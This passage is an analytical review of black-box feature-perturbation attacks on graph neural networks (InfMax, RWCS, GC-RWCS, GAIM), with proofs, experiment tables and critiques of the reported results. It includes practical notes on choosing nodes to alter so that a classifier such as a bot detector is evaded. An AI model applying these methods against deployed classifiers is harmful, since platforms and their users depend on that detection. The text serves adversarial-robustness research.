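Summing these inequalities over all targets shows that $h$ is submodular. It is also monotone, because the probability $F_j$ never decreases as its argument grows.

If account B's threshold is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, altering A has an expected gain of 1/3, and so does altering C, whether or not the attacker has already altered A. Averaging over the possible thresholds removes the jump from 0 to 1.

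The proof is short because the spread stops after one step, so there is no need to show, as Mossel and Roch did, that diminishing returns at each node survive a whole cascade, in which every newly active node can activate others. The thresholds can depend on one another, because the expected value of a sum doesn't change when its terms are correlated. Since $h$ is an explicit formula, the attacker can compute it directly after choosing the functions $F_j$, without the thousands of simulations that a cascade needs.

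Greedy selection is now guaranteed to reach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible $h(S)$. It also achieves at least 63% of the best possible increase in $h(S)$, because the greedy argument bounds the remaining gap relative to the starting gap. This matters because $h(S)$ includes the mistakes that the model makes without any attack, which could make the first guarantee almost meaningless. If the model starts with 15% of nodes wrong and the best attack would bring that to 30%, the first guarantee gives an expected error of only 19%, while the second gives at least 24%. The degree limit doesn't weaken either guarantee, since it removes the same candidates for the greedy attacker and the optimal one.

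A better general guarantee for two-sided graphs is NP-hard to achieve. If each threshold is uniform between 0 and a number smaller than every nonzero weight, then $F_j$ is concave and any single seed connected to a target always activates it. The attacker's problem is then a coverage problem, and Kempe and colleagues point out that guaranteeing more than 63% of the best possible coverage is NP-hard.

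### Thresholds from 1,000 trained GCNs

Concavity means that the probability density of $\theta_j$ never rises as $\theta_j$ increases from zero. Ma and colleagues checked this on Cora by training a GCN 1,000 times from different random starting parameters and calculating every node's threshold each time. They drew a histogram of the 1,000 values for each of three randomly chosen nodes, with more nodes in an appendix. In most cases the density fell as the threshold increased, as the proof requires.

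They didn't know $\rho$, so they set it to 1. This is harmless if $\rho$ is about the same in every trained model, because a different value could then only stretch the horizontal axis.

Other features of the test are more of a concern:

- The proof requires every $F_j$ to be concave, and "most cases" is not all of them. Exceptions might not do much damage, since returns could still diminish in the sum over all targets, but then the proof no longer guarantees it.
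- Negative thresholds are ambiguous. The ratio of margin to effect is negative if the node is already wrong and the perturbation hurts it, but also if the node is right and the perturbation helps it. The first node counts as a mistake whatever the attacker does, and the second never becomes one.
- The relevant range is narrow. Each target's weights add up to 1, so if the attacker alters a random 1% of the nodes, the average total weight at a target is only 0.01. A well-chosen set has a larger effect, but for many targets only the shape of $F_j$ very close to zero matters, and a histogram with wide bars would hide it.
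- All 1,000 models are GCNs. The histograms are no evidence about GAT or JK-Net, whose outputs the matrix $B$ describes less well in the first place.

Concavity is also doubtful for nodes that a model classifies confidently. If retraining produces a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds, the density rises until it reaches the peak. Concavity then requires the peak to be at zero or below, so at least half of the thresholds would be negative. With a harmful perturbation, the model would misclassify the node at least half the time before any attack. A GCN on Cora is right about 85% of the time, so for concavity to hold, the distributions would have to be lopsided, with a peak near zero and a long tail to the right.

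Ma and colleagues use two distributions in their algorithms, one of which is a normal distribution centered on zero. Taken literally, it implies that the model misclassifies half of all nodes even without any attack. They accept that their distributions probably differ a lot from the real ones, and justify them by how well the resulting attacks work.

### One victim and the average victim

The expected number of mistakes is an average over everything the attacker can't see, including how the victim's training turned out. A real attacker faces one trained model, whose thresholds are fixed numbers. The average is less useful the further a single model's number of mistakes can be from it.

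If the thresholds were independent, the misclassification rate on Cora's 2,708 nodes would be within 2.6 percentage points of its expected value at least 95% of the time. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that a sum of independent terms is far from its expected value. Ma and colleagues mention this argument but reject the assumption of independence, since the predictions for adjacent nodes should be correlated. They leave the analysis of dependent thresholds to future work.

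Dependence between nodes can greatly increase the deviation that the same inequality allows. If Cora's nodes came in groups of 50 that were always misclassified together, there would be only 54 independent groups, and the allowed deviation would be 18 points.

Thresholds depend on each other through shared denominators as well as through neighbors. The effect $g_{jk}$ in each denominator depends only on the node's correct class and its rival. Cora has seven classes, and therefore 42 such pairs, so many of its thousands of nodes have the same denominator. If one training run produces a model that is half as sensitive to $\epsilon$ as usual, every positive threshold in the graph doubles.

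The 2021 experiments contain a rough test of this. Ma and colleagues ran each attack in 40 independent trials with the same perturbation vector and reported the standard error of the mean accuracy. Multiplying that error by $\sqrt{40}$ gives the standard deviation between trials. The last column below shows the largest standard deviation that independent predictions could produce on a test set of about 540 nodes. The attacked rows use the version of their method that assumes uniform thresholds, with the 10% degree limit.

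| Victim on Cora | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between trials | Limit if nodes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no attack | 85.5% | about 1 point | 1.5 points |
| GCN, attacked | 68.8% | about 4 points | 2 points |
| JKNetMaxpool, no attack | 85.9% | under 1 point | 1.5 points |
| JKNetMaxpool, attacked | 56.5% | about 13 points | 2 points |

Without an attack, accuracy varies no more than it would under independence. Under attack, it varies about twice that much for the GCN and six times that much for JKNetMaxpool. Some copies of the same model on the same graph must be far more vulnerable than others, as one would expect if their thresholds vary together. Average damage is a reasonable guide for a GCN but a poor one for an individual JK-Net.

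The 63% guarantee compares the greedy set with the set that does best on average over possible victims. Someone who knew the actual thresholds could choose a more damaging set, and the proof doesn't limit how much more damage it would do. The guarantee also applies to the function $h$ that the attacker has assumed. If the assumed distributions are wrong, greedy selection still reaches at least 63% of the optimum, but for the wrong function.

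An attacker who could query the victim model might narrow this gap, though the attack would then no longer be strictly black-box. Ma and colleagues suggest that a few queries could improve the estimate of how the thresholds are distributed, even if they are too few to train an attack by reinforcement learning.

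## The InfMax algorithms and their test results

The attacker can't see the thresholds, so they have to assume a distribution for them to run a greedy attack. Ma and colleagues tried two simple distributions in 2021. Each gives a formula that the attacker can compute from the graph alone.

### InfMax-Unif and InfMax-Norm

For the attack they call InfMax-Unif, Ma and colleagues assumed that every threshold is uniform between $-b$ and $a$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive. The expected number of mistakes is then

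$$h(S) = \frac{1}{a+b}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[\min\big(s_j(S),\,a\big) + b\Big],$$

where $s_j(S)$ is again the total weight with which the selected nodes reach node $j$. The value of $b$ doesn't affect the choice of nodes, because it adds the same amount to every set's score and $a+b$ divides every score equally. The attacker therefore only has to maximize

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}\min\big(s_j(S),\,a\big).$$

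Each target contributes the weight it receives, up to a cap of $a$. Once a target reaches the cap, sending it more weight gains nothing, so the attacker does better by picking nodes that reach other targets.

For InfMax-Norm, the thresholds follow a normal distribution centered on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives

$$h(S) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[1 + \mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{s_j(S)}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)\right].$$

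The error function, erf, rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows from zero, so it acts as a softer cap on each target's contribution. A target contributes 68% of its maximum when it receives a weight of $\sigma$, and 95% when it receives $2\sigma$.

Both attacks use the same greedy loop:

1. Compute $B = M^L$, and set the received weight $s_j$ of every target to zero.
2. For each node the attacker may alter, compute how much the objective would rise if the attacker added that node to $S$.
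3. Add the node with the largest rise, and add its column of $B$ to the received weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $S$ has $r$ nodes.

Both distributions are concave where they need to be, so the 63% guarantee applies to either formula.

### Time and memory

Each round goes through the $N \times N$ matrix once, so the selection takes roughly $rN^2$ steps after the attacker has computed $B$. That is about 200 million steps for 27 nodes on Cora and 77 billion for 197 nodes on Pubmed. An ordinary computer can handle both, since each step is only an addition and a comparison.

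Memory runs out sooner. The table shows the size of the full matrix at four bytes per entry.

| Graph | Nodes | Size of $M^L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 29 MB |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 1.6 GB |
| Flickr | 89,250 | 32 GB |
| Reddit | 232,965 | 217 GB |
| TwiBot-22 | 1,000,000 | 4 TB |

Yang and colleagues left RWCS, GC-RWCS and both InfMax attacks out of their experiments on Flickr and Reddit, citing scalability. Storing only the nonzero entries would help on a sparse graph such as Cora, but probably much less on Reddit, where a post has dozens of neighbors on average and four steps can reach a large part of the graph.

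An attacker can run RWCS without the matrix by giving every node a score of 1 and passing the scores along the edges $L$ times to get the column sums, much as Richardson and Domingos did with their customers. The InfMax attacks need the individual entries, because the cap applies to each target separately. However, an attacker could compute a few columns at a time, discard them, and use Leskovec and colleagues' lazy evaluation to avoid recomputing most of them in later rounds. This would take longer but use far less memory.

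### An example with eight nodes

Suppose nodes $u$ and $v$ are each joined to $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, but not to each other. Three more nodes, $w$, $y_1$ and $y_2$, form a separate triangle. The model has one layer, the attacker may alter two nodes, and every node has a threshold of 0.3.

Both $u$ and $v$ average over four nodes, including themselves, and all the other nodes average over three. Node $u$ therefore reaches itself with weight 1/4 and each $x$ with weight 1/3, so $u$ and $v$ each have a column sum of 1.25. Each $x$ has a column sum of 0.83, and each triangle node has 1.

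RWCS picks $u$ and $v$, the two nodes with the largest column sums. Both nodes reach the same three neighbors, and either one alone would have made the model misclassify those neighbors.

InfMax-Unif with $a = 0.3$ caps each target's contribution at 0.3. Node $u$ adds 0.25 from itself and 0.3 from each $x$, a total of 1.15. Node $v$ would add the same, so suppose the attacker breaks the tie by picking $u$. All three $x$ nodes are now at the cap, so $v$ would add only 0.25 from itself. A triangle node would add 0.3 from each of three targets, or 0.9, so the attacker picks $w$.

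| Altered nodes | Weight at $u$ | Weight at $v$ | Weight at each $x$ | Weight at each triangle node | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ and $v$ (RWCS) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0 | 3 of 8 |
| $u$ and $w$ (InfMax-Unif) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 6 of 8 |

No other pair causes more than six mistakes. InfMax-Norm with $\sigma = 0.3$ makes the same choice by a smaller relative margin. Once $u$ is chosen, a triangle node adds 1.10 expected mistakes and $v$ adds 0.66, because the softer cap still counts some of the additional weight sent to the $x$ nodes.

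Avoiding overlap isn't always right, though. If the perturbation were half as strong, every threshold would double to 0.6. Altering $u$ and $v$ would still cause three mistakes, because together they send each $x$ a weight of 0.67. Altering $u$ and $w$ would cause none, yet an attacker who kept $a$ at 0.3 would choose that pair. With $a = 0.6$, the attacker would pick $v$ second, because its gain would be 1.05, compared with 1 for a triangle node. So the attacker needs at least a rough idea of how large the thresholds are.

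### RWCS and GC-RWCS as special cases

If $a$ is so large that no target can reach the cap, the objective becomes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i\in S}B_{ji} = \sum_{i\in S}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{N}B_{ji}\Big),$$

which is the sum of the column sums of the selected nodes. The best choice is then to take the largest column sums, so RWCS is InfMax-Unif with a very large $a$, as Ma and colleagues point out.

In fact, $a = 1$ is already large enough, because each row of $B$ adds up to 1. The standard assumption in influence maximization, that thresholds are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, would therefore give RWCS again here, with no correction for overlap. In a marketing network, returns still diminish under that assumption because influence spreads over several steps. The attack has only one step, so overlap matters only if some targets can receive more weight than they need.

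At the other extreme, when $a is smaller than every nonzero entry of $B$, each target within $L$ steps of a selected node contributes exactly $a$, so maximizing the objective means reaching as many nodes as possible. Raising $a$ from there to 1 gradually shifts the goal to sending as much total weight as possible.

GC-RWCS fits the same form if we leave out the step that removes the neighbors of each chosen node. In its table, each target's row has a 1 for the 30 nodes that influence the target most and a 0 for every other node. With this table in place of $B$ and $a = 1$, a target counts once, no matter how many of its 30 nodes the attacker chooses. GC-RWCS achieves the same effect by deleting the target's row after one of those nodes is chosen.

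InfMax-Unif differs from GC-RWCS mainly in keeping the actual weights. When $a$ is 0.01, InfMax-Unif gives nearly full credit to a node that sends a target a weight of 0.009, while GC-RWCS gives it full credit or none, depending on its rank. InfMax-Unif also has only two settings, $L$ and $a$. GC-RWCS has three: $L$, the length $l$ of the lists, and the distance $k$ within which it removes neighbors.

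### The WSDM 2022 experiments

Ma and colleagues attacked a two-layer GCN, a two-layer GAT and a seven-layer JKNetMaxpool on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. They tested each model on each dataset under the 10% and 30% degree limits, which gives 18 combinations. They set $L = 4$ and $a = \sigma = 0.01$ throughout. As in their 2020 paper, the attacker altered 1% of the nodes. Each result is an average over 40 trials.

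The researchers computed the perturbation vector from the 20 separately trained GCNs. Before choosing the most important features, they discarded any whose average gradient had the same sign in fewer than 16 of the 20 models. They changed each chosen feature by 10 in the direction indicated by most of the models. They used one vector per dataset for all three victim models, so it contained no information specific to GAT or JK-Net.

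The table gives test accuracy with the 10% limit.

| Nodes chosen by | Cora, GCN | Cora, GAT | Cora, JKNetMaxpool | Citeseer, GCN | Pubmed, GCN | Pubmed, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.5% | 87.7% | 85.9% | 75.0% | 85.7% | 85.2% |
| Random | 77.6% | 71.5% | 70.5% | 69.7% | 79.1% | 72.8% |
| Degree | 73.4% | 65.9% | 63.9% | 63.9% | 73.2% | 62.2% |
| RWCS | 75.7% | 69.6% | 75.0% | 69.5% | 78.1% | 71.5% |
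| GC-RWCS | 70.0% | 57.5% | 57.6% | 60.5% | 70.4% | 55.4% |
| InfMax-Unif | 68.8% | 55.9% | 56.5% | 60.7% | 69.5% | 53.7% |
| InfMax-Norm | 69.1% | 57.1% | 56.9% | 60.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% |

Since the attacker alters 1% of the nodes, each percentage point of lost accuracy corresponds to about one extra mistake per altered node. For the GCN on Cora, each node that InfMax-Unif chose caused about 17 mistakes, compared with 12 for a high-degree node and 8 for a random node. Choosing nodes at random therefore did nearly half as much damage as InfMax-Unif.

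InfMax-Unif did more damage than every older method in 16 of the 18 combinations, and InfMax-Norm did so in 15. (Yang and colleagues got conflicting results when they reran these attacks in 2024.) The gain over GC-RWCS was usually small, with a median of about 1 percentage point for either attack. GC-RWCS had already achieved most of the improvement over simple rules. On Cora with the 10% limit, it beat the best of those rules by 2.4 to 6.8 points, depending on the victim.

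The gain was larger on Pubmed, particularly with the 30% limit. InfMax-Unif lowered GAT's accuracy there to 64.1%, compared with 69.1% for GC-RWCS, and JKNetMaxpool's to 66.3%, compared with 70.8%. One possible explanation, which nobody seems to have tested, is that well-connected nodes take up many of the 30 places on each target's list. If a strict degree limit rules those nodes out, GC-RWCS would have little information left about the target, while the InfMax attacks could still use the smaller weights.

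Many of the small gains were statistically significant. With JKNetMaxpool on Cora, for example, InfMax-Unif was only 1.1 points ahead of GC-RWCS, and the standard error of each average was about 2 points. But Ma and colleagues used a paired test, which compares the two attacks within each trial, so differences between trials largely cancel out. By this test, InfMax-Unif was significantly better than the best older method in 15 of the 18 combinations. The test doesn't account for the choice of perturbation vector, because each dataset had only one.

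The comparison of InfMax-Unif with RWCS is the clearest evidence that the cap is useful. The two attacks used the same matrix, perturbation and victims, and differed only in $a$, which was 0.01 for InfMax-Unif and 1 for RWCS. InfMax-Unif was one of the two strongest attacks, whereas RWCS, with the 30% limit, did no better than random selection in any of the nine combinations of model and dataset. For GAT on Cora, accuracy was 81.9% under RWCS, 74.1% with random nodes and 59.1% under InfMax-Unif.

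The comparison with GC-RWCS is less informative about why the new attacks work, because GC-RWCS also removes neighbors. Ma and colleagues note that the new attacks beat it without any such heuristic. They don't report results for GC-RWCS without neighbor removal, which would have shown how much the real weights contribute on their own.

### Where the chosen nodes are

To see which nodes the attacks chose, Ma and colleagues generated a small graph with four communities from a stochastic block model. This model divides nodes into groups and randomly generates edges, with the probability of an edge between two nodes depending on their groups. They drew the graph once for each attack and marked the chosen nodes.

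GC-RWCS and the two InfMax attacks spread their nodes more evenly over the four communities than the weaker methods did. This fits a common view in influence maximization that good seeds tend to be far apart. It also suggests why the InfMax attacks don't need a rule about neighbors. Once the attacker has altered one node in a community, many of the targets there have reached the cap, so altering a node in another community has more effect. However, the drawing is only an illustration, since it shows one small artificial graph and doesn't measure how many predictions change.

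### How much the settings matter

In theory, the best $a$ and $\sigma$ depend on the dataset and the perturbation vector. Ma and colleagues varied each from 0.005 to 0.02 and found that the attacks were fairly insensitive to the choice. The result is reassuring, but the range spans only a factor of four. Because thresholds are inversely proportional to the perturbation's strength, the test roughly covers errors of a factor of two in either direction in the attacker's estimate of that strength. An attacker who never sees a prediction could easily be further off.

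An earlier version of the experiments was a tougher test. It used the 2020 setup, with a strength of 1 and a perturbation vector built from the victim model's own gradients. By the same scaling, a strength ten times lower calls for an $a$ ten times higher, so if Ma and colleagues kept $a$ at 0.01, it was well below the value suggested by the theory. InfMax-Unif still did more damage than GC-RWCS in all nine combinations with the 10% limit, though only by 0.1 to 1.7 points.

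The two setups also show how much the perturbation itself matters. The table gives accuracy on Cora with the 10% limit.

| Victim | Setup | Random | Degree | GC-RWCS | InfMax-Unif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 2020, strength 1 | 81.7% | 78.7% | 78.3% | 77.9% |
| GCN | 2021, strength 10 | 77.6% | 73.4% | 70.0% | 68.8% |
| GAT | 2020, strength 1 | 72.6% | 66.6% | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| GAT | 2021, strength 10 | 71.5% | 65.9% | 57.5% | 55.9% |

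For the GCN, InfMax-Unif was only 0.8 points ahead of the degree rule in the 2020 setup but 4.6 points ahead in the 2021 setup. Its advantage over this very simple rule therefore seems to depend on a strong perturbation. The comparison isn't perfect because the source of the vector also changed, but using the victim's own gradients should have made the weaker perturbation more effective.

GAT's accuracy was almost the same in both setups, possibly because its attention weights depend on the features. A strength of 1 might already be enough for an altered node to dominate its neighbors' averages, so increasing it further would change little.

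Ma and colleagues also varied the strength directly, but only from 0 to 1 and only in the 2020 setup. Their main results use a strength of 10, so this test omits most of the range up to that value.

### Is a change of 10 small?

In 2020 Ma and colleagues described the perturbation as a small constant noise vector. It is small in the number of entries it changes. An attacker who changes about 29 features in each of 27 documents on Cora alters about 0.02% of the entries in the feature table.

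The size of each change is another matter. The features come from DGL, a software library for graph models that supplies standard datasets, and its version of Cora has row-normalized features. DGL's *RowFeatNormalizer* performs this operation by dividing each feature of a node by the sum of that node's features, so that they add up to 1. If a document contains 20 words from the vocabulary, each of those words has a value of 0.05 and all the others have 0. Adding 10 to one feature is then a change 200 times as large as the value of a word that is actually there. (Ma, Deng and Mei, in *GNN-Attack-InfMax*, the code for the 2021 experiments, list an older release of the library, 0.4.3, so this assumes that it normalized the features in the same way.)

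No edit to a document's text could produce such a change. The features of any two normalized documents differ by at most 2 in total, even if they have no words in common. The 2021 perturbation totals nearly 300, over 100 times the change from replacing a document with a completely different one. Even the strength of 1 used in 2020 produces a total change of nearly 30. The 2021 perturbation can also push features far below zero, which is impossible for a real document. A platform that checked whether values were between 0 and 1 would catch every altered node.

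All the selection methods used the same vector, so the comparison is fair at that strength. But the eight-node example shows that the best choice of nodes can change when the perturbation gets weaker. Suppose $a = 0.01$ is about right for a strength of 10. At a strength of 0.1, thresholds would be 100 times as high, so the matching value would be $a = 1$ and InfMax-Unif would become RWCS. Even at that strength, changing 29 features by 0.1 each adds up to 2.9, which is more than any edit to a document could achieve. This argument is rough because nobody measured the right value of $a$, but it suggests that overlap would matter much less for realistic edits to Cora documents. Such edits would also cause far fewer mistakes.

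The number 10 has no fixed meaning outside these datasets. In a bot detector that used raw follower counts, adding 10 followers would be a trivial change. The importance of a perturbation depends on how far it moves a feature compared with that feature's normal variation, and on whether the attacker could really make the change.

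## From 2024: joint choice of nodes and perturbations, and injected nodes

The InfMax attacks choose which nodes to alter and then make the same change to all of them. This is wasteful if the nodes differ. For example, adding a profile picture does nothing for an account that already has one. GAIM (Yang et al., 2024) computes a separate change for each node before choosing which ones to alter.

### How GAIM scores a node

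To find these changes, the attacker has to know which features move which predictions. GAIM estimates this with a surrogate SGC, a GCN without the nonlinearities:

1. Train the SGC on the graph.
2. For each node $i$ that the attacker may alter, each nearby node $j$ and each class $c$, find the permitted change to $i$'s features that does most to move $j$'s prediction to $c$.
3. If that change is enough to make the SGC switch $j$ to $c$, put $j$ on $i$'s list for $c$.
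4. Score $i$ by the length of its longest list.
5. Merge the changes behind that list into a single perturbation for $i$, by keeping the feature changes that occur most often.
6. Select the highest-scoring nodes, and count each affected node for only one of them.

Step 2 looks expensive, but the SGC makes it easy. Its logits are linear in the features, so adding $\epsilon$ to the features of $i$ raises the logit of class $c$ at node $j$ by $\alpha_{ij}\,\epsilon \cdot w_c$. Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight with which $i$ reaches $j$ after all the layers, and $w_c$ is the column of the learned matrix for class $c$. If the SGC currently assigns $j$ to class $\hat c$, the lead of $\hat c$ over $c$ falls by

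$$\alpha_{ij}\sum_{d} \epsilon_d\,(w_{dc} - w_{d\hat c}).$$

Each feature $d$ has a minimum and a maximum permitted value. The best choice is to raise the feature to its maximum if $w_{dc} - w_{d\hat c}$ is positive and lower it to its minimum if it is negative. The attacker may change only a limited number of features, so GAIM ranks them by how much changing each one reduces the lead and keeps the top ones. This only requires sorting, although Yang and colleagues describe it as linear programming. The result is exact for the SGC because each feature's contribution is independent of the others.

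Suppose an account has three yes/no features with values 0, 1 and 0, the differences $w_{dc} - w_{d\hat c}$ are 2, −1.5 and 0.5, and the attacker may change two features. Switching the first on contributes 2, switching the second off contributes 1.5, and switching the third on contributes 0.5. GAIM makes the first two changes, for a total of 3.5. The lead then falls by 1.4 for a neighbor that the account reaches with weight 0.4, and by 0.7 for one that it reaches with weight 0.2. If both leads were 1, only the first neighbor's predicted class would change.

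Yang and colleagues observed that the best changes to a node for its different neighbors were very similar, so they merged them in step 5. This similarity follows from the formula, because the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ multiplies every feature's contribution by the same amount and so doesn't affect the direction or ranking of the changes. For a given node $i$, two neighbors can have different best changes only if their current classes or their new classes differ.

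GAIM uses a separate list for each class so that a merged perturbation can't push different neighbors toward different classes, with features that work against each other. Yang and colleagues call this requirement perturbation consistency. When they removed it, the attack's success rate fell by about 4 percentage points on average.

### Known thresholds, separate scores

GAIM is close to the threshold model of 2021. Write $G_i$ for the total contribution of the features that GAIM keeps, which was 3.5 in the example, and $m_j$ for the lead at node $j$. Node $j$ switches if

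$$\alpha_{ij} > \frac{m_j}{G_i}.$$

This threshold is again a margin divided by the perturbation's effect on that margin. Ma and colleagues treated the threshold as random, whereas Yang and colleagues estimate it from the surrogate. It now depends on both the target and the node the attacker alters.

GAIM has the advantage of a rough estimate of which nodes are close to switching, but it considers each altered node alone. Suppose two accounts can each reduce a neighbor's lead by 0.7, and the lead is 1. Altering both would switch the neighbor, but altering either one alone would not, so GAIM doesn't count the neighbor for either account. InfMax-Unif adds up the weights from different nodes, but it has no estimate of how much weight each target needs.

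Yang and colleagues also don't prove that their selection is close to the best possible. If each candidate had one fixed list of nodes, the problem would be to choose $r$ lists that cover as many nodes as possible. The number of nodes covered is submodular, so greedy selection would reach at least 63% of the maximum. The paper's introduction describes a greedy loop that repeatedly adds the node with the most additional influence, but the method section describes scoring the candidates and taking the top ones. If GAIM computes the scores in a single pass, it can assign neighbors to a weak early candidate that would have been more useful to a stronger later one, and the 63% guarantee doesn't apply. Even a valid guarantee would apply to the surrogate's predictions, not the victim's.

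The lists also count any changed prediction, so a node that the model misclassified before the attack can appear on a list because the perturbation would correct it.

Yang and colleagues call the setting black-box because the attacker sees neither the victim's parameters nor its predictions. But training the SGC requires labels, so GAIM is a gray-box attack by Jin and colleagues' definitions. In GAIM, both the choice of nodes and the perturbation depend on labels, whereas in the InfMax attacks only the perturbation vector did.

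### Attacks on a chosen label

An attacker who wants a particular kind of mistake can shorten the lists. Yang and colleagues tested two versions:

- In a Type I attack, the lists include only nodes that the surrogate currently assigns to a chosen class. The aim is to lower the model's accuracy on that class.
- In a Type II attack, they include only nodes that would switch to a chosen class. The aim is to make the model assign that class to as many nodes as possible.

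For a bot operator these are the same attack, because with only two classes, every account no longer classified as "bot" is classified as "human". Either version suits the operator better than an untargeted attack, in which getting a real person flagged as a bot counts equally as a success.

With more classes, Type II is harder because the node has to switch to one particular wrong class rather than any wrong class, and Yang and colleagues found it somewhat less effective. Their Type I attack reduced accuracy on the targeted classes by an average of 69% on Cora, 36% on Citeseer, 42% on Pubmed, 20% on Flickr and 93% on Reddit. They showed only the three most affected classes for each graph, so these figures may overstate what an attacker could do to an arbitrary class.

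The InfMax attacks push every prediction in the same direction, so they can't make the model misclassify nodes in the class that the perturbation favors most. GAIM also avoids this limit, because it can push toward a different class at each altered node.

### What GAIM gains from each part

Yang and colleagues attacked two-layer GCN, GAT and JKNetMaxpool models. On the three citation networks, the attacker altered 2% of the features of 1% of the nodes, and could not choose from the 10% of nodes with the highest degree. The older methods all shared one perturbation vector, built from 20 separately trained GCNs as in the 2021 paper. The table gives test accuracy averaged over 20 trials.

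| Nodes chosen by | Cora, GCN | Cora, GAT | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, GAT | Pubmed, GCN | Pubmed, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.3% | 85.0% | 74.9% | 74.6% | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| Random | 82.6% | 71.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% | 81.3% | 66.1% |
| Degree | 80.0% | 64.1% | 65.8% | 61.6% | 74.3% | 53.7% |
| PageRank | 81.9% | 70.9% | 68.6% | 65.1% | 76.6% | 58.7% |
| RWCS | 80.7% | 66.4% | 69.9% | 69.0% | 80.7% | 78.8% |
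| GC-RWCS | 83.1% | 54.4% | 65.8% | 60.1% | 82.1% | 78.9% |
| InfMax-Unif | 83.5% | 52.7% | 65.1% | 60.2% | 81.8% | 78.5% |
| GAIM | 67.6% | 61.2% | 57.1% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 47.8% |

GAIM did the most damage in eight of the nine combinations of model and graph. The exception was GAT on Cora, where InfMax-Unif was 8.5 points ahead. GAIM lowered accuracy by an average of 22.0 points on Cora, 20.5 on Citeseer and 31.6 on Pubmed. (The paper's text gives 21.0%, 21.7% and 13.0%. The Pubmed figure is clearly inconsistent with its own table.)

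These comparisons mix two advantages, because GAIM both chooses different nodes and changes them differently. Yang and colleagues separated the two by running GAIM with one shared perturbation for all the nodes. The GCN's accuracy on Cora was then 77.7%, compared with 67.4% under the full attack in the same experiment. Attacking randomly chosen nodes had left accuracy at 82.6%. So if the shared perturbation was the one the older methods used, GAIM's choice of nodes lowered accuracy by about 5 points and its tailored perturbations lowered it by about 10 more.

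The shares vary by model and graph. With JKNetMaxpool on Citeseer, accuracy was 70.5% under random selection, 57.4% under GAIM with a shared perturbation, and 51.3% under the full attack. Choosing the nodes therefore lowered accuracy by 13 points, and tailoring the perturbation lowered it by another 6. Over all nine combinations, accuracy fell by an average of 24.7 points, of which 7.8 came from applying the shared perturbation to random nodes, about 9.5 from choosing the nodes, and 7.4 from tailoring.

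Because GAIM always moves a feature to one of its limits, it keeps yes/no features at 0 or 1. On Cora this means adding and deleting whole words, which an attacker could do, unlike the change of 10 in the 2021 experiments. But changing 2% of Cora's features would hardly be subtle, because that is about 29 words and the average document contains only about 18 words from the vocabulary.

It's less clear whether the changes to Pubmed were realistic. Yang and colleagues list its features as binary, whereas *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats them as continuous. If GAIM moved continuous word scores all the way to 0 or 1, the size of those changes may explain some of its unusually large effect on Pubmed.

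Yang and colleagues also increased the budget. When the attacker altered 5% of the nodes, the GCN's accuracy averaged 24.5% over the three citation networks, close to the 21% expected from random guessing. Letting the attacker change more features per node strengthened the attack at first but then made little difference, so a small number of features seem to cause most of the drop in accuracy.

### Why did InfMax do worse than random selection?

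In Yang and colleagues' tests, InfMax-Unif did less damage than random selection in five of the nine combinations. This contradicts the 2021 results, in which it beat random selection every time. For the GCN on Cora, the gap was only 0.9 points, which could be chance, since accuracy varied by about 2 points between trials. For GAT on Pubmed, the gap was 12.4 points, which is too large to be chance.

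A weaker perturbation is an obvious possible explanation. Yang and colleagues say they copied the settings of the original papers, but they don't state how strong the shared vector was. In their tests, random selection lowered the GCN's accuracy by 3.7 points on both Cora and Pubmed. Ma and colleagues measured drops of 3.8 and 3.7 points with a strength of 1, and 7.9 and 6.6 points with a strength of 10. So Yang and colleagues' vector had about the same effect as the weaker of these two.

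But InfMax-Unif also worked at that strength. The table shows how many points lower the victim's accuracy was under InfMax-Unif than under random selection. A negative number means random selection lowered it more.

| Victim | Ma and colleagues, strength 1 | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 3.8 | −0.9 |
| GAT, Cora | 17.0 | 18.9 |
| GCN, Citeseer | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| GAT, Citeseer | 11.8 | 8.6 |
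| GCN, Pubmed | 4.9 | −0.5 |
| GAT, Pubmed | 16.5 | −12.4 |

The two sets of results agree well on Citeseer and for GAT on Cora. They disagree for the GCN on Cora and for everything on Pubmed. JKNetMaxpool also did badly under InfMax-Unif in Ma and colleagues' tests but not in Yang and colleagues' tests on Cora and Pubmed. Those results aren't comparable, because Ma and colleagues used seven layers instead of two.

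Different versions of the graphs could matter on Cora, where Yang and colleagues used only the 2,485 nodes in the largest connected component, but they can't explain the difference on Pubmed, where both groups used 19,717 nodes.

Another possible explanation is a difference in the code that selects the nodes. On Pubmed, all four methods that rely on $M^L$ did badly, while PageRank did well. This is odd because RWCS and PageRank rank nodes in similar ways, and in Ma and colleagues' tests they always did similar damage on Pubmed. An error in computing or using the matrix for Pubmed would affect all four methods. But it wouldn't explain the results on Cora, where the nodes chosen by InfMax-Unif were the best choice against GAT and worse than random against the GCN. InfMax-Unif uses only the graph, so it should have chosen the same nodes for both victims.

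A third possible explanation for the change in ranking is the victims' training settings. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* compared attacks on GNNs with fixed settings and with settings tuned for each dataset. For a GCN on Cora, tuning changed the measured result of a PGD attack by 11 to 15 points at four of the five budgets. However, the ranking of the attacks hardly changed, so the comparison gives this explanation little support.

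Yang and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy, and the published details aren't enough to explain it, but it affects how to interpret GAIM's lead. With the shared perturbation, GAIM reduced the GCN's accuracy on Cora by 8.6 points. In Ma and colleagues' tests at strength 1, InfMax-Unif reduced it by 7.6 points. By that comparison, the two ways of choosing nodes are about equally good, and most of GAIM's advantage comes from tailoring the perturbation. GAIM's lead over the degree rule is more reliable, since degree is easy to compute correctly.

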